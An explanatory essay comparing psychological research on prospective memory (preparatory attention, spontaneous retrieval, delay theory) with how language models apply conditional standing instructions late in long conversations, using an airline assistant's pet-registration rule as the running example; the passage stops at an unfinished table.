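# Cue-triggered and maintained intentions: whether AI systems apply standing instructions late in a long interaction

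## Remembered intentions in people and standing instructions in AI systems

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action later without being asked at that moment, such as posting a letter on the way to work or taking a pill with breakfast. Retrospective memory is recalling past information when asked, such as the name of a street or the words on a list. The two overlap, because people who have forgotten what they intended to do cannot act on it. But someone can know that she has a letter to post and still walk past the postbox without posting it.

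Psychologists distinguish event-based intentions, which fall due when something happens (giving Anna a message when you see her), from time-based intentions, which fall due at a certain hour or after a certain interval (taking the cake out in forty minutes). The event is the *cue*, and the work under way when it appears is the *ongoing task*. *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* (Valdez and Bugg, 2026) describes a student who means to hand in an assignment when she gets back to her dorm room, and who meanwhile goes to class, writes an essay and talks with friends. This counts as prospective memory partly because she is busy with other things during the delay. Laboratory versions shorten the delay to minutes. Participants repeatedly judge whether a string of letters forms a word, and are also told to press a certain key if the word *rake* appears.

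In ordinary memory tests, the experimenter asks the participant to search her memory. McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015) point out in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* that no one makes such a request when you meet a friend for whom you have a message. You have to remember the message while you greet her and ask how she is feeling. Psychologists disagree about how that happens.

The same problem arises for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company writes its rules once, at the start, and a rule may become relevant only after dozens of messages about something else. In *TriggerBench*, a set of tests for this situation, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define prospective memory in models as the ability to "spontaneously recall and act on latent constraints without direct prompts". They note that most earlier tests of memory in long interactions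 asked the model explicit questions, and so measured retrospective memory.

### Two accounts of how an intention comes back

On the *reflexive-associative account*, forming an intention creates a link in long-term memory between a cue and an action. When the person later processes the cue fully, the link can lead her to retrieve the action automatically, even if she was not watching for the cue. McDaniel and his co-authors, who proposed the account, say the intention may seem to "pop" into mind. Retrieval can still fail if the link was initially weak or if the person barely processes the cue.

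On the *preparatory account*, a cue cannot do this alone. In the psychologist Rebekah Smith's preparatory attentional and memory processes (PAM) theory, a person must already have committed some attention before she can recognise a cue as a cue. She then uses retrospective memory to distinguish the cue from everything else and to recall the action. Because attention is limited, an intention should always leave less of it for the ongoing task. Smith tested this prediction in 2003 by timing people's work on that task.

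PAM does not require constant preparation, and a person may not think of an intention at all until the period in which she could carry it out. Smith and colleagues made this clarification in 2007, as reported in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember* (Cohen, Jaudas and Gollwitzer, 2008). Someone who means to buy milk on the way home can forget about it at her desk, as long as she is prepared by the time she nears the shop. The preparation also need not be conscious. This makes the theory harder to refute than it first appears, because a participant who reports thinking only about the ongoing task may still have been prepared.

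*Monitoring* means checking for a cue, or keeping an intention active, while doing something else. It takes effort, so people do better to monitor selectively. In an example from Valdez and Bugg, someone with a message for a friend watches for him on campus, where he usually is, and relaxes at the gym. The psychologist Melissa Guynn proposed that monitoring has two parts. In this example, they would be a readiness that lasts as long as the person is on campus and a quick check made only when somebody with the friend's hair colour comes by. Valdez and Bugg reproduced the pattern that Guynn's model predicts in a task close to her original one, but found little support for the model in the word-judging task that most researchers use. The distinction is still useful for AI systems, where keeping a rule in view and checking each message against it are separate engineering tasks.

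A small piece of mathematics shows where the two accounts collide. Smith and her colleague Ute Bayen built a model of these tasks on PAM's assumptions, and Blondelle, Quaglino and colleagues (2024), in *I Won't Forget to Do It If It's Important*, used it to analyse an experiment of their own. Let *P* be the probability that a person engages preparatory attention on a given trial, *M* the probability that she then recognises the target word, and *g* the probability that, having failed to recognise it, she guesses that it is a target anyway. Her chance of responding to a target is then

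*P* × [*M* + (1 − *M*) × *g*].

If *P* = 0.6, *M* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.08, the result is about 54 percent. The values of *P* and *M* are only illustrative, but Blondelle and colleagues fixed *g* at 0.08 in advance, based on the share of targets among the trials. If *P* rises to 0.9, the result rises to 82 percent, even though the person knows the target words no better than before. If *P* is zero, the result is zero regardless of *M*. Defenders of the reflexive-associative account reject that consequence because they think a well-learned cue can still get a response without preparation.

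In *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval* (2000), McDaniel and Einstein argued that people sometimes watch for the event that should prompt an intended action and sometimes rely on the event to bring the intention back. They do not think the event will always do so. Nobody in the dispute denies that monitoring exists or that it helps. The disagreement is over whether preparation is *necessary*, and one clear case of success without it would show that it is not.

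McDaniel and Einstein expect spontaneous retrieval mainly with *focal* cues, whose relevant features the ongoing task already requires a person to process. For someone judging whether letter strings are words, *rake* is a focal cue because she has to read it as a word anyway. "Any word beginning with *r*" is *nonfocal* because the judgement does not require attention to first letters, so she has to make an extra check.

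### Rules for an airline assistant

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Its *context* is everything it can read as it produces the next token. This consists of the conversation so far, any documents the software has supplied and, usually at the top, a *system prompt*, which is text the deployer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, although some researchers count the two separately. The model itself ordinarily carries nothing over from one turn to the next, so the software supplies all the accumulated text again each turn.

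Suppose the system prompt for an airline's customer assistant includes the instruction "If a customer mentions travelling with an animal, say it must be registered 48 hours ahead". A customer spends 59 turns on seats, baggage fees and a misspelt surname. At turn 60 she writes either "I'm travelling with an animal" or "my spaniel is coming too".

The line is a *standing instruction*, given once and meant to hold for the rest of the interaction. Specifically, it is a *conditional rule*, which applies only when its *trigger* occurs ("trigger" is the usual word for models where psychologists write "cue"). It is event-based despite the 48 hours, because the customer's remark makes it due, not the passage of time. The *depth* is the amount of text or number of turns between the instruction and its trigger. At a guess of 150 tokens a turn, the mention of the spaniel comes at a depth of nearly 9,000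 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can take in.

The same system prompt might also contain an *always-on rule*, which applies to every reply, such as "Never use exclamation marks". Research on memory needs to separate this kind of rule from the animal rule, though people tend to group both under "following the system prompt". The exclamation-mark rule applies to all sixty replies in a sixty-turn conversation, so a breach is visible even at turn 4. Each compliant reply also stays in the context. By turn 60 the model has fifty-nine examples of replies without exclamation marks to continue from, and it might go on avoiding them even if someone deleted the rule. The context contains no such examples for the animal rule. Until turn 60, a model that is following that rule and a model that has lost it produce the same replies. Good results on always-on rules are therefore weak evidence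 about conditional ones.

Some rules fall between cue-triggered and maintained intentions. An instruction to end each reply with a set phrase applies to every reply but is carried out only at the end, so it has a kind of trigger, and the wait for it is always short.

An assistant can also apply a conditional rule when it shouldn't. If the customer writes that she is flying out to see her sister, who has just bought a cat, she has mentioned an animal but isn't travelling with one. A reply about registration would be a *false alarm*, meaning an action on an instruction whose condition is not met. An assistant that attached the 48-hour notice to every message would never miss a travelling pet, but its replies would not be evidence that it remembered the instruction. For this reason, the *TriggerBench* tests include cases in which silence is correct because something in the conversation has already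 settled the matter. In the airline example, the customer might have decided to leave the dog at home. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) describes a memory system for personal assistants that handles such cases by keeping the record of a settled commitment but no longer giving it priority.

### What the comparison with people assumes

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), an experiment on formatting instructions, treats instruction-following in models as a "functional analog" of prospective memory, which seems the right strength for the claim. In both cases, an instruction comes early, other work fills the gap, and a later event makes the instruction due without anyone pointing this out. This functional similarity doesn't show whether a model is conscious, has intentions in the human sense, or experiences anything like suddenly remembering an errand. The shared vocabulary can mislead, because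 "attention" in a language model is a calculation that weights parts of the context, whereas in PAM it is a limited mental resource that people divide between tasks.

The disagreement over whether preparation is necessary does apply to AI systems. If the reflexive-associative account describes the assistant better, processing the turn-60 message should be enough to make it apply the rule, with no preparation in the preceding turns. If the preparatory account is better, the assistant should apply the rule reliably only when something in the model or the surrounding software has kept the rule active or checks incoming messages against it.

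The two versions of the customer's message help to tell these apart. "I'm travelling with an animal" repeats the rule almost word for word. "My spaniel is coming too" shares no important word with the rule, so the model has to infer that a spaniel is an animal and that "coming too" means travelling. Any current model can make both inferences when asked, but sorting out a seat doesn't require them, which makes the spaniel closer to a nonfocal cue. A model that applies the rule after the first message but not after the second is probably relying on the overlap in wording.

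### Three ways the rule can fail

Suppose the assistant answers the spaniel message cheerfully and does not mention registration. The cause could lie in any of three places.

The airline's rule may no longer be in the text the model receives. Long conversations cost money to process, and some software cuts or summarises older text to save space. If the software removed the rule, or shortened it to "follow company policy on baggage and pets", the model had nothing specific to apply. This is a *storage failure*. Researchers have to infer what a person has in memory, but an engineer can often check whether a model still had the rule by reading the text that the software sent at turn 60.

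In a *trigger failure*, the rule is still in the context, word for word, but the spaniel does not prompt the system to apply it. This is the classic lapse of prospective memory. An air traffic controller at Los Angeles once held a commuter aircraft on a runway and then, before clearing it for take-off, cleared a second aircraft to land. If anyone had asked what she planned to do with the waiting aircraft, she could almost certainly have told them. Cohen and colleagues studied this kind of lapse in the laboratory. They gave students between one and six words to watch for during another task, after making sure that everyone had learned the words perfectly. On average, students responded to the words only 70 to 80 percent of the time when they appeared, however many words they had been given. Students with one to four words could still recall all of them at the end, so forgetting the words cannot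 explain their misses.

The remaining possibility is an *action failure*, in which the trigger works but the action does not follow. For example, the customer may have asked at turn 12 for one-word answers, and the model gives that request priority over the animal rule even though the rule has been triggered. People face a similar conflict because they have to interrupt the ongoing task to do what they intended.

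Some evidence from people suggests that noticing the moment to act and carrying out the action draw on different abilities. Alnajashi (2026), in *Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory detection*, had 84 adults judge which of two words was longer. In one block, they also had to press a key whenever both words began with the same letter, which was easy to do but easy to miss. In another, the cue was a conspicuous change of typeface, but the action was more complicated, because they had to count the letters in both words and choose a key according to the total. People who could repeat longer strings of digits backwards were better at noticing the matching letters. This skill did not predict success in the typeface block, and a direct test confirmed the difference.

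Alnajashi measured resistance to distraction by how much a conflicting colour word slowed people in naming the colour of its ink. This resistance predicted success in the typeface block, but here a direct test found no reliable difference between the blocks. The evidence for a separate noticing stage is decent, though it is correlational and comes mostly from female students. There is little evidence for a distinct ability behind the action. The typeface block also mixes recalling what to do with doing it, so it does not isolate failures of action.

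An obvious check on the airline assistant is to ask it afterwards what the rule about animals is. A wrong answer suggests a storage failure, or at least that the model cannot find the text. A right answer shows only that the rule was available, because the question names the topic and prompts a search, which the spaniel message did not do. Zhang and colleagues build this check into their tests by pairing scenarios with matched retrospective controls, so that they can compare a model's ability to report a constraint with its ability to apply one unasked.

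Telling a trigger failure from an action failure is harder, since both leave the customer with the same reply. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. If that text mentions the 48 hours and the reply does not, the trigger worked. If the text doesn't mention them either, the trigger probably failed, but this is weak evidence because written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens inside a model. Repeating the animal rule just before each reply might fix a trigger failure. If the trigger worked but the rule conflicted with a request for one-word answers, the airline's instructions need to state which takes precedence.

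## Smith's 2003 experiment: does holding an intention slow other work?

In 2003, Rebekah Smith used the word-judging task to test whether holding an intention takes attention away from other work. Half of her participants only judged the letter strings. The other half also had to press a separate key whenever they saw one of six target words they had learned beforehand.

Smith compared how quickly the two groups judged strings that were not targets. A response to a target could be slow simply because the person has to recognise the word, recall what to do about it and find another key, none of which an ordinary string requires. The participants who held the intention still took longer over ordinary strings, both words and nonwords. Cohen and colleagues, who later reused the words from Smith's experiment, put the slowing at roughly 300 to 400 milliseconds, a large delay for a judgement that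 usually takes well under a second.

Researchers call this slowing the *cost* of an intention. It is the average response time on ordinary trials with the intention minus the average time without it. Mittal's 2026 experiment on formatting instructions tests for a counterpart in language models.

Participants who slowed down more in Smith's experiment also responded to more targets. McDaniel and colleagues cite both the slowing and this correlation as evidence for monitoring. The correlation is weaker evidence, because a conscientious participant might work slowly and also catch more targets without one causing the other. Cohen and colleagues also found no relationship between slowing and remembering in their own data.

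### Why preparation has to come first

Smith's PAM theory explains the slowdown by proposing that the participant checks whether the strings she reads are among her six cue words. She can answer that from memory, but something has to prompt her to check. The task only requires her to decide whether a string such as *rake* is a word, and once she has decided, she has no further reason to search her memory. On Smith's account, preparatory attention prompts the check by keeping her ready to treat a string as a possible cue, so it has to be in place before she recognises one.

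This also explains why participants respond more slowly on trials without a target. A participant can't check only the target words, because she would have to recognise them first to know when to check. She therefore has to be ready for a target even when the string turns out to be ordinary.

The preparatory account predicts slowing only because attention is limited. If staying ready took no attention, people could be prepared all the time and their response times would not change. *Loads and loads and loads*, a study of how different kinds of load affect prospective memory, notes that the account predicts slowing in *every* prospective memory task. Critics have challenged that prediction with tasks in which people seem to remember without slowing down.

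### Separating readiness from memory for the words

On the preparatory account, someone can miss a target because her readiness lapsed or because she was ready but failed to recognise the word. The formula in the previous section comes from a model that Smith and Ute Bayen published in 2004 to distinguish these two causes. *P* stands for being prepared, *M* for telling targets from other words and *g* for guessing "target".

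Researchers call the model a multinomial processing tree because each trial follows a series of branches to one of several responses. The ongoing task in the original version was to judge whether colours matched. A diagram in *Are subjective sleepiness and sleep quality related to prospective memory?* shows separate probabilities for detecting a match, detecting a mismatch and guessing "match" when unsure. These keep mistakes about colour from distorting the estimates of memory. Four kinds of trial (target or ordinary word, matching or not) and three possible responses give twelve categories of data, which University of Tübingen documentation lists for Smith and Bayen's results.

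*P* and *M* can be worked out from just two of the rates in those data. Let *H* be the share of targets for which the person presses the special key, and *F* the share of ordinary words for which she presses it by mistake. A false alarm happens when she is prepared, can't tell that the word is ordinary, and guesses wrongly:

*F* = *P* × (1 − *M*) × *g*.

She gets a target right by recognising it or by the same sort of guess, so *H* = *P* × *M* + *F*. Rearranging gives *P* × *M* = *H* − *F* and *P* × (1 − *M*) = *F* / *g*, which add up to *P*.

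Suppose Ruth and Omar each respond to 63 percent of targets, and *g* is 0.10. Ruth presses the key on 1 percent of ordinary words and Omar on 3 percent.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| *H* − *F* | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| *F* / *g* | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| *P* (prepared) | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| *M* (can tell targets from other words) | 0.86 | 0.67 |

They remember equally often but for different reasons. Omar is prepared more of the time but knows his words less well. A researcher who looked only at the 63 percent would miss this difference.

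The estimates depend heavily on a few false alarms and on the value chosen for *g*. If *g* were 0.05, Omar's *P* would be 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

The tree model assumes that an unprepared person never responds to a target, so it can't settle the dispute between the two accounts. If seeing *rake* reminded someone of the intention when she had not been preparing at all, her key press would still raise the estimate of *P*. The model is useful for finding out which part of remembering is affected by a drug, a reward or old age.

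*M* also covers only remembering *when* to act. Blondelle and colleagues distinguish this from remembering *what* to do, which is trivial if the action is always pressing the same key but not if it is buying a particular medicine. Gümüsdagli, Bayen and Schaper have added parameters and response categories to the tree to estimate memory for the action separately.

### One conspicuous target, or six ordinary ones

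In 2007, Smith and three colleagues found in each of their experiments that holding an intention slowed other work even with a single, very salient target. They concluded that remembering to carry out an intention requires preparatory attention and that spontaneous retrieval does not occur.

The results show that people were doing something extra, but not that they would have failed without it, so they don't support so strong a conclusion. Einstein and McDaniel argued in a 2010 reply, *Prospective Memory and What Costs Do Not Reveal About Retrieval Processes*, that an overall slowing of other work does not identify the process that brings the intention back. Laboratory conditions make the problem worse because, as McDaniel and colleagues point out, participants often meet the target only minutes after hearing about it, in a setting that encourages them to watch for it whether or not they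 need to.

Cohen and colleagues also suspected that the instructions contributed to the slowing. In the 2007 experiments, participants could press the special key before, after or instead of judging whether the string was a word, so they may have delayed that judgement while they decided whether the string was a target. Cohen and colleagues told their own participants always to judge the string first. In a pilot study with six targets, participants given this instruction were about 150 milliseconds slower, less than half the slowing Smith found, and only on words.

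The main experiment varied the number of targets from none to six, with sixteen students in each group. Everyone did a block of 252 judgements without any intention, then a second block with the intention if they had targets. Students with no targets judged words 129 milliseconds faster the second time, through practice. Those with one target sped up by 146 milliseconds, so the intention did not measurably slow them. The improvement shrank to 69 milliseconds with two targets, 50 with three and 28 with four. Students with five or six targets were slightly slower in the second block than in the first. The differences from the control group were statistically reliable from three targets upwards. In a straight-line fit to the results, each added target slowed judgements by about 27 milliseconds.

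The result for one target goes against PAM, though with groups of sixteen a small cost could easily have gone undetected. The nonword results are more informative. Students sped up on nonwords in every group, and the number of targets made no orderly difference. If they had set aside some of their attention for the whole block, their responses to both words and nonwords should have been slower. Cohen and colleagues suggest that after deciding that a string was a word, students sometimes checked it against their list of targets. Nonwords didn't need this second step because they couldn't be targets.

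### Slower because more careful

In 2013, Shayne Loft and Roger Remington questioned what both sides had assumed until then, that slowing means monitoring and that monitoring takes attention away from the ongoing task. In their experiment, participants could respond only after a tone, which came either immediately or after a delay of up to 1.6 seconds.

People normally do much better with a focal cue, such as the word *offer*, than with a nonfocal one, such as any animal. When Loft and Remington made them wait 600 milliseconds before answering, the difference disappeared. With a harder nonfocal cue, the syllable *tor*, the wait had to be 1.6 seconds. People seemed to have missed nonfocal cues largely because they answered the routine question before they remembered the intention.

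Heathcote, Loft and Remington (2015), in *Slow down and remember to remember!*, turned this into a *delay theory* of the slowing. In this theory, people who hold an intention respond more cautiously in the ongoing task, which gives them time to recall the intention before they make the routine response. They don't have to divert any attention from the ongoing task.

The evidence comes from models in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one of them reaches a threshold. Strickland, Loft and Heathcote (2021), in *Evidence Accumulation Modeling of Event-Based Prospective Memory*, give the time for a response as

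(threshold − starting evidence) / rate + non-decision time,

where non-decision time covers such things as taking in the string and moving a finger. Suppose that the judgement "word" starts with 20 units of evidence, needs 100, and gains 200 units a second. The decision takes 0.4 seconds. If an intention draws attention away and the rate drops to 160, the decision takes 0.5 seconds. If the rate stays the same but the person becomes more careful and raises her threshold to 120, it also takes 0.5 seconds. The cost is 100 milliseconds either way. Now suppose that the intention needs 0.45 seconds to reach a threshold of its own. It loses to a decision that takes 0.4 seconds and beats one that takes 0.5.

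A lower rate for the correct answer and a higher threshold both increase the average response time, but a lower rate makes errors more common and a higher threshold makes them rarer. They also change the spread of response times differently, so researchers can tell them apart using the full data. Heathcote and colleagues fitted two such models to two new data sets and to data that earlier researchers had taken as evidence that holding an intention uses up attention. The intention had little effect on the rates but consistently raised the thresholds.

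They also reanalysed another group's data and found that participants had raised their thresholds mainly for responses to strings that might contain a target. That would explain Cohen's results, since a student whose targets are all words has reason to be careful only about answering "word". The evidence for this selective caution is mixed, however. Strickland and colleagues report that another team found higher thresholds for both answers, and that in their own work some participants were selective and others were not.

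Delay theory is also consistent with recall that doesn't slow other work. *A Brief Introduction*, a page from McDaniel's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, explains that under this theory some cues bring back the intention so quickly that people don't need to wait.

### Does the delay do any good?

Heathcote and colleagues had modelled only the ongoing task. *Investigating the effects of ongoing task bias on prospective memory* notes that they had therefore not shown that being careful helps people remember. People might slow down only because they have been told the task is more complicated.

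Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel (2018), in *Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory*, tested this by giving groups different instructions. One group had an ordinary prospective memory task. A second was told to be careful in the ongoing task and not to look for targets, because the intention would pop into mind. A third was told to check for a target on every trial. The careful group raised its thresholds but remembered no more often than the ordinary group and less often than the group that checked.

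That seems to count against delay theory. Strickland and colleagues reply that the careful group was also told it needn't look for targets, which may have hurt remembering as much as the caution helped. The objection is fair, but in making it they concede that looking for targets has some benefit beyond the delay.

To measure these influences separately, Strickland, Loft, Remington and Heathcote published a *decision-control* model in 2018, in which "word", "nonword" and the intention compete in a three-way race. A participant can prepare by raising the thresholds for the ongoing task or lowering the threshold for the intention. When a target appears, it can make evidence for the intention build up faster and slow the build-up of evidence for the other two answers, which they call reactive inhibition.

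They tested the model in two experiments with nearly 4,000 trials per participant, because most studies include too few targets to fit such a model. Thresholds in the ongoing task rose, as delay theory predicts, and rates on ordinary trials did not fall. But the raised thresholds contributed much less to remembering than lowering the threshold for the intention did, and their contribution was small. Reactive inhibition correlated most strongly with success across participants. It was greater for focal targets than for nonfocal ones, and when the experimenters had stressed the intention's importance.

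Proponents of delay theory had thus found that the delay explains why people slow down on the ongoing task better than it explains why they remember the intention. Their results don't fit either of the older accounts neatly. Much of the processing happens when the target appears, as the reflexive-associative account holds. But a lowered threshold for the intention is a form of preparation, and it need not slow the ongoing task at all. If that is right, the absence of slowing is poor evidence that someone was unprepared, and slowing is poor evidence that she needed to be prepared.

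Attempts to repeat the tone experiment have produced evidence against the strong form of delay theory, which predicts that enough time should make all cues equally easy. Ball, Vogel and colleagues (2020) found no effect of delay in a close replication with the syllable *tor*, in a variant with a slightly different tone procedure, or when the cue was any word beginning with *s*. Only their last experiment, with 249 participants, showed the expected narrowing of the gap between focal and nonfocal cues, and even delays as long as 2.5 seconds never completely removed that gap. If delay were a substitute for attention, people with poor control of attention should have gained most from it, but they didn't. Monitoring theories had predicted that these people would gain nothing, and that prediction failed too.

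*Retrieval in prospective memory* (2019) reports another test that paired a nonfocal cue people can identify quickly with an ongoing task that takes them longer. This should have given people enough time to remember the intention. People still remembered more often with a focal cue, even though they delayed their responses less.

### What recent researchers make of the cost

Most recent work again treats the slowdown as a sign of monitoring. Valdez and Bugg (2026) do so, and describe a general consensus that monitoring is demanding. The theorists they cite do agree on this, but that description leaves out the modelling results, which nobody has explained away for the word-judging task. Valdez and Bugg also note that people in this task usually become slower without becoming less accurate, as one would expect if they were being more cautious. In some other tasks, such as matching colours,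 an intention makes people less accurate, which caution alone can't easily explain.

Laera, Del Missier and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for cues over time*, let participants press a key to see how likely it was that a target would appear within the next four trials. With this information, participants responded to 89 percent of targets, compared with a little over 80 percent without it, and their word judgements took about 20 milliseconds longer. Laera and colleagues conclude that people attend to the intention when they expect to need it. The timing of the extra effort fits monitoring well, but people could equally become more careful when they expect a target, and checking the display was itself an extra task.

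The difficulty of the ongoing task may explain part of the disagreement. Judging letter strings is easy, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that people may have attention to spare while doing it. An intention could then use that spare attention, perhaps at the expense of daydreaming, without slowing the judgements. *Prospective Memory in the Red Zone* applies the decision-control model to a far more demanding task, in which participants monitor ships crossing the ocean on a display. In simulations of this kind, and of air traffic control, Strickland and colleagues find that the intention takes capacity from the ongoing work. Smith's claim about limited attention may therefore hold for people working near their limit, even if caution explains most of the slowing in the kind of task she used.

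## Experiments in which people recall an intention without watching for its cue

To test whether people need to prepare, researchers have to get them to stop preparing, show them the cue anyway and see whether they remember. Measuring how much people slow down cannot settle the question.

McDaniel and colleagues list the ways they have found to discourage people from watching for the cue. They leave memory out of the study's title and present the study as research on how quickly people judge words. They use a single target, describe it as a secondary interest and delay it for many trials. Sometimes they tell everyone that only 5 percent of participants will see it. They also let people press the key several trials late, because requiring an immediate response gives people a reason to keep watching.

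### How a stored link could bring back an action

McDaniel and his co-authors think the stored link between a cue and an action works mainly through the hippocampus and the surrounding medial temporal lobes. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch had described that part of the brain as a system that automatically retrieves whatever a person associates with a cue, as long as they process the cue fully.

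Fully processing the cue takes more than seeing it. People generally remember something best when they think about it in the same way as when they learned it, which psychologists call *encoding specificity*. A student who learned *rake* as a word with a meaning has a good chance of remembering her intention if she reads the word for its meaning, but a worse chance if she only counts its letters.

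McDaniel and Einstein also proposed a less direct way of recalling an intention, *discrepancy plus search*. The cue seems different to the person from the items around it, perhaps because she reads it unusually easily, and she searches her memory for the reason. She doesn't have to watch for the cue, but the search takes effort once the cue appears.

McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (2004), in *Cue-focused and reflexive-associative processes in prospective memory retrieval*, found evidence for the direct route when the cue and the action were associated with each other. With these pairs, people remembered more often and recalled the precise action. Their success did not fall when their attention was divided, or when they saw the other words beforehand, which should have made the target stand out less. But the results depended on the association, so they don't show that an arbitrary pairing,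 such as *rake* with a key, works as well.

### Why the ongoing task matters

Encoding specificity explains why *rake* is a focal cue in the word-judging task and an initial *r* is not. Judging whether *rake* is a word repeats much of what the student did when she learned it as a target. Whether a cue is focal depends on the task. If she were sorting words alphabetically, the letter *r* would be focal.

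Cona, Bisiacchi and colleagues give an everyday example in *Effects of cue focality on the neural mechanisms of prospective memory* (2016). Talking with a friend about the theatre is likely to remind you to give him his ticket for *Romeo and Juliet*, but less likely to remind you that you also have his ticket for a baseball game.

In *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval* (2005), Einstein and colleagues compared focal cues with nonfocal ones, using syllables as the nonfocal cues. People slowed down less when they held a focal cue in mind than a nonfocal one, and less for one focal cue than for several. Stressing the importance of the intention made people slow down more but improved remembering only for nonfocal cues. The extra watching seems not to have helped with focal cues, though people who already catch most of them have little room to improve. In their fifth experiment,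 they looked for spontaneous retrieval directly. They concluded that it can support good prospective memory and that people differ in how much they rely on it.

### One target after 500 judgements

People might miss a syllable used as a nonfocal cue simply because syllables are harder to watch for than whole words. Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues (2010), in *Focal/Nonfocal Cue Effects in Prospective Memory*, confirmed that syllables are harder, but found that initial letters are about as easy to watch for as words. They therefore used either a particular word or an initial letter as the cue in their later experiments.

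In the fourth experiment, participants made more than 500 word judgements, and the target appeared only once, at the end. People tend to watch less as trials go by, especially if no target appears, and Scullin and colleagues encouraged this by emphasising the word judgements. By the time the target appeared, participants waiting for a word showed no sign of monitoring, yet they did well. Those waiting for a letter showed little monitoring and did very badly, and their success depended on whether they had still been watching shortly before the target appeared.

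The letter group's failure is evidence against the idea that the word group succeeded by preparing at a level too low to slow them down. Letters are about as easy to watch for as words, so that preparation should have helped the letter group too. A defender of the preparatory account could reply that a faint readiness is enough for a word but not for a letter. That is possible, because cues that are equally easy for someone who is watching hard may not be equally easy for someone who is barely watching. But it would also mean that people notice a word cue mainly because of the ongoing task, which is close to what McDaniel and Einstein claim.

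Repetition cannot explain the word group's advantage in Scullin's experiment, because each person saw only one target. In other experiments, researchers often show a focal word several times but use a different word each time for a nonfocal category, so people get more practice with the focal cue. *Prior task experience and comparable stimulus exposure* (2017) reports that the difference in remembering disappears when people have prior experience of the task and comparable exposure to the cues.

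### Intentions that people have set aside

Researchers can also give people a reason not to watch for the cue. In 2009, Scullin, Einstein and McDaniel asked participants to press a key if they saw a word such as *writer* while rating how easily words brought an image to mind. They then told participants that the rating task would come later and that the instruction did not apply until then. In the meantime, participants judged whether letter strings were words, and *writer* unexpectedly appeared several times. They responded to it more slowly than to similar words that had never been cues.

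Familiarity with the recently learned words is unlikely to explain this slowing. The same researchers found it only when the intention was suspended, and not when they had told participants that it was finished, even though participants had learned the words in both cases.

Response times can't show what came to mind. In a study presented at a conference in 2014, Einstein and three colleagues interrupted people during a suspended phase and asked what they were thinking about. The interruptions always came after a neutral word, which sometimes directly followed a target. Before the first target, none of the 82 participants reported thinking about the intention. Just after it, about 40 percent did.

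Participants may have been prepared even when none reported thinking about the intention, since PAM allows for unconscious preparation. The rise to 40 percent is harder to reconcile with PAM, because the cue apparently brought back an intention that participants had no reason to prepare for. But most participants still did not report thinking about it, and those who did were not supposed to act on it. The study is therefore better evidence that a cue can bring an intention to mind than that people will reliably carry it out.

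Brain imaging could in principle detect preparation that response times miss. In a 2013 study, McDaniel and four colleagues found sustained activity in frontal and parietal regions while people waited for the syllable *tor*, but none while they waited for a particular word. But when Cona and colleagues later pooled the available studies, they found that people waiting for focal cues also used frontal and parietal regions associated with monitoring. Activity for the two kinds of cue differed reliably only once the cue arrived. The focal results for the waiting period came from just six experiments with 110 people. Cona and colleagues suggest that frequent cues had encouraged people to watch even though they didn't need to. If so, most imaging studies have not tested people who had stopped watching.

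### Could people prepare without slowing down?

Smith replied to such findings in 2010. According to Windless and Pereira (2017), she argued that preparation can include processes far more subtle than the monitoring these experiments measure. The decision-control model gives her reply some support, since lowering the threshold for an intention can prepare a person without slowing other work.

Harrison, Mullet and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective memory*, looked for such preparation in three experiments with 176 students. Each student made 320 word judgements with an intention and 320 without one. The target was a single word, such as *level*. Students were told that only 5 percent of participants would see it, but it appeared four times. In Smith's 2007 experiments, people with a single conspicuous target had slowed by an average of 88 milliseconds. Harrison and colleagues pooled their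 data, leaving out the first half of one experiment, in which some students had slowed down. The pooled data gave them a 99 percent chance of detecting even a small slowing, and they found none.

They also divided 88 of the students according to whether they had slowed down at all. The 54 who had slowed down responded to 45 percent of targets, and so did the 34 who hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because individual response times vary a good deal by chance. Some students were probably in the wrong group, which would hide a real difference.

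Harrison and colleagues accept that they can't rule out all preparation. But Smith's theory gained much of its support from the slowing. If preparation can use too little attention to measure, the theory no longer gains support from slowing or loses it when people remember without slowing down. An unconscious readiness that takes no attention and lasts for hundreds of trials would also be hard to distinguish from a stored link. A lowered threshold is easier to test because researchers can estimate it, but they need many targets to do so, and frequent targets encourage people to watch for them.

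On balance, these experiments count against the claim that people must commit measurable attention before they can recall an intention when its cue appears. They do not show whether some other lasting change, beyond the link between cue and intention, makes a person more responsive to the cue.

### The multiprocess framework

McDaniel and Einstein call their position the *multiprocess framework* because it includes both monitoring and spontaneous retrieval. They argue that how much people rely on each depends on the cue, the ongoing task, the importance of the intention and the person.

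Studies of ageing fit this division. Older adults tend to have more trouble with effortful attention, so they should do worse when they have to monitor. McDaniel and colleagues cite a study that found an age difference for a nonfocal cue but not for a focal cue, where people could rely on spontaneous retrieval. In another study, older adults with a larger hippocampus and surrounding region did better with focal cues but not with nonfocal ones. A single process that was just harder for nonfocal cues would not obviously produce that pattern.

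In 2013, Scullin, McDaniel and Jill Shelton proposed a *dynamic* version, in which people switch between the two processes according to whether they expect a cue. Suppose a man means to return a neighbour's drill. He forgets about it all day, then sees the drill in his hallway, remembers, and begins to listen for her car. Noticing one cue has led him to watch for another. If she doesn't come home, he stops listening and won't think of the drill again until something else reminds him.

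The dynamic version overlaps with Smith's clarification that people need to be prepared only during the period when they could act. Something still has to bring the intention back when that period begins, and spontaneous retrieval could do so. The dynamic version also explains how missing one cue can lead to missing several, since the person never starts watching for the others.

### Remembering under a heavy load

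If retrieval were fully automatic, it should succeed however busy a person was. Harrison and colleagues tested this by giving students an extra task during half of their word judgements. In the first experiment, students listened to spoken digits and pressed a key after two odd digits in a row. In the other two, they said a random digit aloud every second. Saying random digits was much harder, and in the second experiment it increased the average time for a word judgement from about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds.

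The table shows how often students responded to the target word. The figures for the second experiment cover only the second half of the block, when the intention no longer slowed students down.

| Extra task | Appearance of the target | Without extra task | With extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
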